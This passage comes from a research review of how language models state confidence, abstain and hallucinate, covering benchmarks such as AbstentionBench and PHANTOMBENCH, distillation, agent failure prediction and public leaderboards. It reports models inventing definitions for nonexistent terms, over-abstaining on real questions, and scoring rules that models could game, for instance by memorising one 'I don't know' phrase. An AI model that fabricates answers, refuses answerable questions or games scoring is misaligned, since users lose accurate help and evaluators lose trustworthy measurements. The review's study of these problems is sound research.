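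CoCal's low ECE may be partly due to luck. In the version behind these ECE figures, the companion is trained to predict the question's success rate for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. If a model gets a question right half the time and the companion can't tell which answers are right, the average target is 25%. This bias lowers confidence, which helps on subjects where the other methods are overconfident. On WebQuestions, the easiest of the factual sets, it made the companion underconfident, with an average confidence of 44% for an accuracy of 57%. The bias can't fully explain the low ECE, because the version trained on plain grades also had an ECE of 0.13 or less on the three factual sets with the highest accuracy.

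### New kinds of unanswerable question

An abstention is a single decision, so it has no calibration to measure. The nearest thing to discrimination is selectivity, which means declining the questions a model should decline and answering the rest. In tests by An and colleagues, Llama 3 8B models that had learned to decline trivia they didn't know also declined most questions that nobody could answer, but the tests covered only a few kinds of question.

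AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets, with questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or have gone out of date. Larger models did little better on it than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where that training is most thorough. Rewarding models only for correctness would be expected to have this effect.

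Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested 23 models, including some newer ones, on questions that no answer key can cover. They invented more than 62,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" (from "nuclear chemistry") and an event called the "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a text collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. The rest presumably don't exist, so any response other than an abstention counts as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rate for about 1,000 invented terms.

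| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
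| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

Most of these models could recognise an invented term when asked whether it existed, but they often defined it when the question assumed it did. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the terms when asked whether they existed and 42% when asked what they meant, so what it learned about declining did not carry over from one wording to the other. Newer versions of Gemini Flash did no better than the older one when asked for a meaning.

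Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models invent more, in line with AbstentionBench. However, their evidence is weakened by the fact that the reasoning models come from different families from the others. A single model, GPT-OSS-20B, invented less when it reasoned more, although the figures leave out responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer.

A low score in the table isn't always a good sign either. Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B abstained most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to decline more questions about common, real ones, so some of their apparent caution is over-abstention. Of 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen checked by hand, 11 included a false claim about something related.

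Ordinary fine-tuning data contains few examples of abstention, and it is hard to see which ones shape a model's behaviour on questions like these. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced abstention to individual training examples in four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They used influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training. The influence of an example $x$ is

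$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x,\theta).$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the example. The function $f$ measures how likely the model is to abstain on 300 questions it should decline, and $H$ describes how the total loss curves around the current weights. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would make the model abstain more.

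In one example with a positive score, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explains that it can't give one for a fictional character. In an example with a negative score, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them confidently.

The researchers then selected 2.5% of the training examples by their scores and retrained each model. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the responses worked much better. Rewriting them as abstentions made the models decline more questions that have no known answer, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models decline fewer. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

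A developer can therefore change how often a model abstains by editing a small part of its training data, and the effect depends on which requests are paired with abstentions. The experiment doesn't show that the change would carry over to kinds of questions nobody had anticipated, because Luo and colleagues chose the examples using questions of the same kind as those in the test. Their main measure also counts only the unanswerable questions a model declines, so a model that declined answerable questions too would not score lower. Their further tests, however, found that the changes were mostly confined to abstention.

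### Later versions of the model

Fu and colleagues' confidence predictor gradually lost discrimination as the model learned new facts.

CoCal's companion transferred better when the model changed through training on a skill. Ni and colleagues trained companions on records from different stretches of the mathematics training and applied each one to the model at other stages. Across the six mismatched pairs, AUROC ranged from 0.869 to 0.893 and ECE from 0.092 to 0.119. A companion trained on records from the whole run did hardly better on the final model, with an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096. Discrimination and calibration therefore both carried over between stages, at least over 120 training steps on one subject.

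The companion also worked on models with a different training history. Its confidence estimates were better than those stated by DCPO-trained models at all three stages the researchers tested. For RLCR-trained models, its estimates were better early in training but not consistently later, probably because the analysis that RLCR adds to each response changes the hidden states too much for the companion to remain reliable.

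Keeping the companion separate also preserved accuracy. After the same number of steps, CoCal's model got an average of 63.8% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 58.8% for DCPO and 53.9% for RLCR. RLCR loses much more accuracy here than in most other comparisons, almost entirely on four small sets of competition problems. However, the companion needs the model's hidden states and does not improve the confidence that the model itself states in words.

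In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's token probabilities. In on-policy distillation, it does so on responses that the student wrote. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The teacher is nearly certain of the answer because it has the solution, and the student learns to reproduce that certainty without having the solution.

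The remedy, CaOPD, changes only the confidence that the student imitates. The student answers each question several times, and its success rate replaces the confidence both in the response and in the teacher's prompt. Eight attempts per question were enough. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on science questions and on tasks that require software tools.

| | Science: accuracy | Science: average confidence | Science: ECE | Tools: accuracy | Tools: average confidence | Tools: ECE |
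|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 |
| Ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 |
| CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 |

Distillation raised the model's confidence but raised its accuracy by more, so the gap between the two shrank and ECE fell slightly. The researchers conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their figures support only the weaker claim that the model was badly overconfident before distillation and remained so afterwards.

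Discrimination collapsed in one case, the tool tasks, where the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This measure gives no credit for ties, and after distillation nearly every answer had a confidence close to 100%. On the science questions, the same measure rose from 0.307 to about 0.39. Results for a second model, Olmo-3-7B, were also mixed.

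The difference between the two methods grew when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tools first and chemistry second. On chemistry questions, the model had an ECE of 0.513 with ordinary distillation and 0.126 with CaOPD, at about the same accuracy. When they trained it on tools alone and then tested it on chemistry, the ECE was 0.599 with ordinary distillation and 0.358 with CaOPD. The CaOPD model therefore stayed much better calibrated after further training than on a subject it had not been trained on.

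### Tasks with many steps

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching, clicking or moving objects in a game, to complete a task. Its user may need to know early whether the attempt will succeed, so that a person can step in. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state with every action the probability that the whole attempt would succeed.

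The training resembles RLCR, but each attempt is graded only at the end. The agent attempts each task six times, and the outcome of an attempt becomes the label for all its steps. The Brier score rewards each step's confidence for being close to that outcome. An additional term keeps the confidences from all collapsing to 0 or 100%.

Measuring discrimination is harder for agents than for single questions. Suppose an agent tries an easy task and a hard task six times each, succeeding five times at the easy one and once at the hard one. If it states 80% confidence on every easy attempt and 20% on every hard one, its AUROC over all twelve attempts is 0.83, but its confidence doesn't indicate which attempts at either task will fail. Hathidara therefore also measured AUROC between tasks, using each task's average confidence, and within tasks, comparing only attempts at the same task.

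The next table shows the results in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The right-hand column gives the range over four variants of the confidence reward, and the AUROC figures cover the first three steps of each attempt.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| AUROC, all attempts together | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
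| AUROC between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| AUROC within tasks | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Success rate of the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

The trained agent was better at predicting which tasks it would fail. The gain was statistically clear for all four variants when all attempts were pooled, but for only one variant between tasks. There was no clear gain within tasks, although those comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

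Training also improved the agent's predictions at the first step, before the simulation had responded to anything. AUROC over all attempts at that step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. When the untrained agent always chose its most likely token, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of every task in a sample of 64.

Much of the improvement in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts go on for longer, so an agent could get an ECE close to zero by always stating 6%.

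The number of steps already taken is another easy clue to the outcome, since a long attempt is probably failing. In an earlier experiment on recorded attempts, a simple formula based on step number and response length predicted the outcome better than the trained confidence in two of three environments. The trained confidence still contained information beyond these two clues. After Hathidara removed their effect, its AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

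In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training by contrast raised AUROC within tasks by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. A live test in WebShop, a simulated online shop, was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

Hathidara's study shows that rewarding accurate confidence can work on tasks with many steps. But Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so the study doesn't test whether an agent trained on household chores would also predict its failures in an online shop. It also doesn't test whether learning to judge confidence on single questions would help an agent.

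### Leading public models

All the experiments so far used open models with at most 70 billion weights, or older and smaller commercial ones. The leading public models have test scores, but their developers have not described how they trained them to handle uncertainty. A good score could come from a confidence reward, abstention examples, or greater knowledge, so nobody outside the companies can attribute it to a particular method. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers tend to leave calibration out of their reports.

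AA-Omniscience is a test of knowledge and hallucination run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the updated version of the test with a score of 48. In the version first published, the score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining did not change it. By the threshold formula for abstention, answering is worthwhile under that scoring when the chance of being right is above 50%.

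If the update kept this rule, a score of 48 could mean that a model answered everything and got 74% right, or that it got 55% right and 7% wrong and declined the rest. The first model would have more knowledge and the second would be much better at recognising which questions it couldn't answer, but the score alone wouldn't show this difference.

The test also counts towards the company's general ranking of models, which is the kind of change Kalai and colleagues asked for. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that ranking, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. Developers who want to rank high therefore have some reason to teach their models to abstain, but a stronger reason to teach them more facts.

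In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) made confidence part of the main score in a separate ranking for models built to make decisions. A right answer scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence in it. Such a score encourages honest confidence only if it is a proper scoring rule, and both proper and improper rules fit this description. The RLCR reward, which is proper, fits if we add 1 and multiply by 50. A score that changes linearly with confidence can also fit, but it is not proper.

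The same ranking includes a version of AA-Omniscience with an "I don't know" option, which now appears in ten different wordings to guard against a model that has learned to pick one familiar phrase. This also addresses the weakness that Jung and Gonen found, but it varies the wording of the option, whereas they varied the question and kept the option to decline.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* takes its approach from research on animals, which can't report their confidence in words. It tests whether models can use their confidence well, without asking them to state it. Frontier models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong evidence that they can judge whether they will answer a question correctly and act on that judgement.

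The models are much worse at judging their overall ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 5, 2026) reports quick results from asking recent models to estimate their own scores on an index of overall capability from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, and recent models generally underestimated themselves. Without a system prompt identifying them, they could identify which company's model family they belonged to, but not their size or version.

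Variengien also gave the models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models inferring their training cutoff and concluding that they must have been released after it. Variengien suggests that the models' beliefs about themselves come more from text about older models than from their own record in training.

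This underestimation can coexist with the overconfidence that most studies find in single answers. A model can judge one answer using the question, its reasoning and its hidden states, but it would need a memory of how it has done on many tasks to rate its general ability. Training on graded answers changes the model's weights without necessarily leaving a record that it can report.
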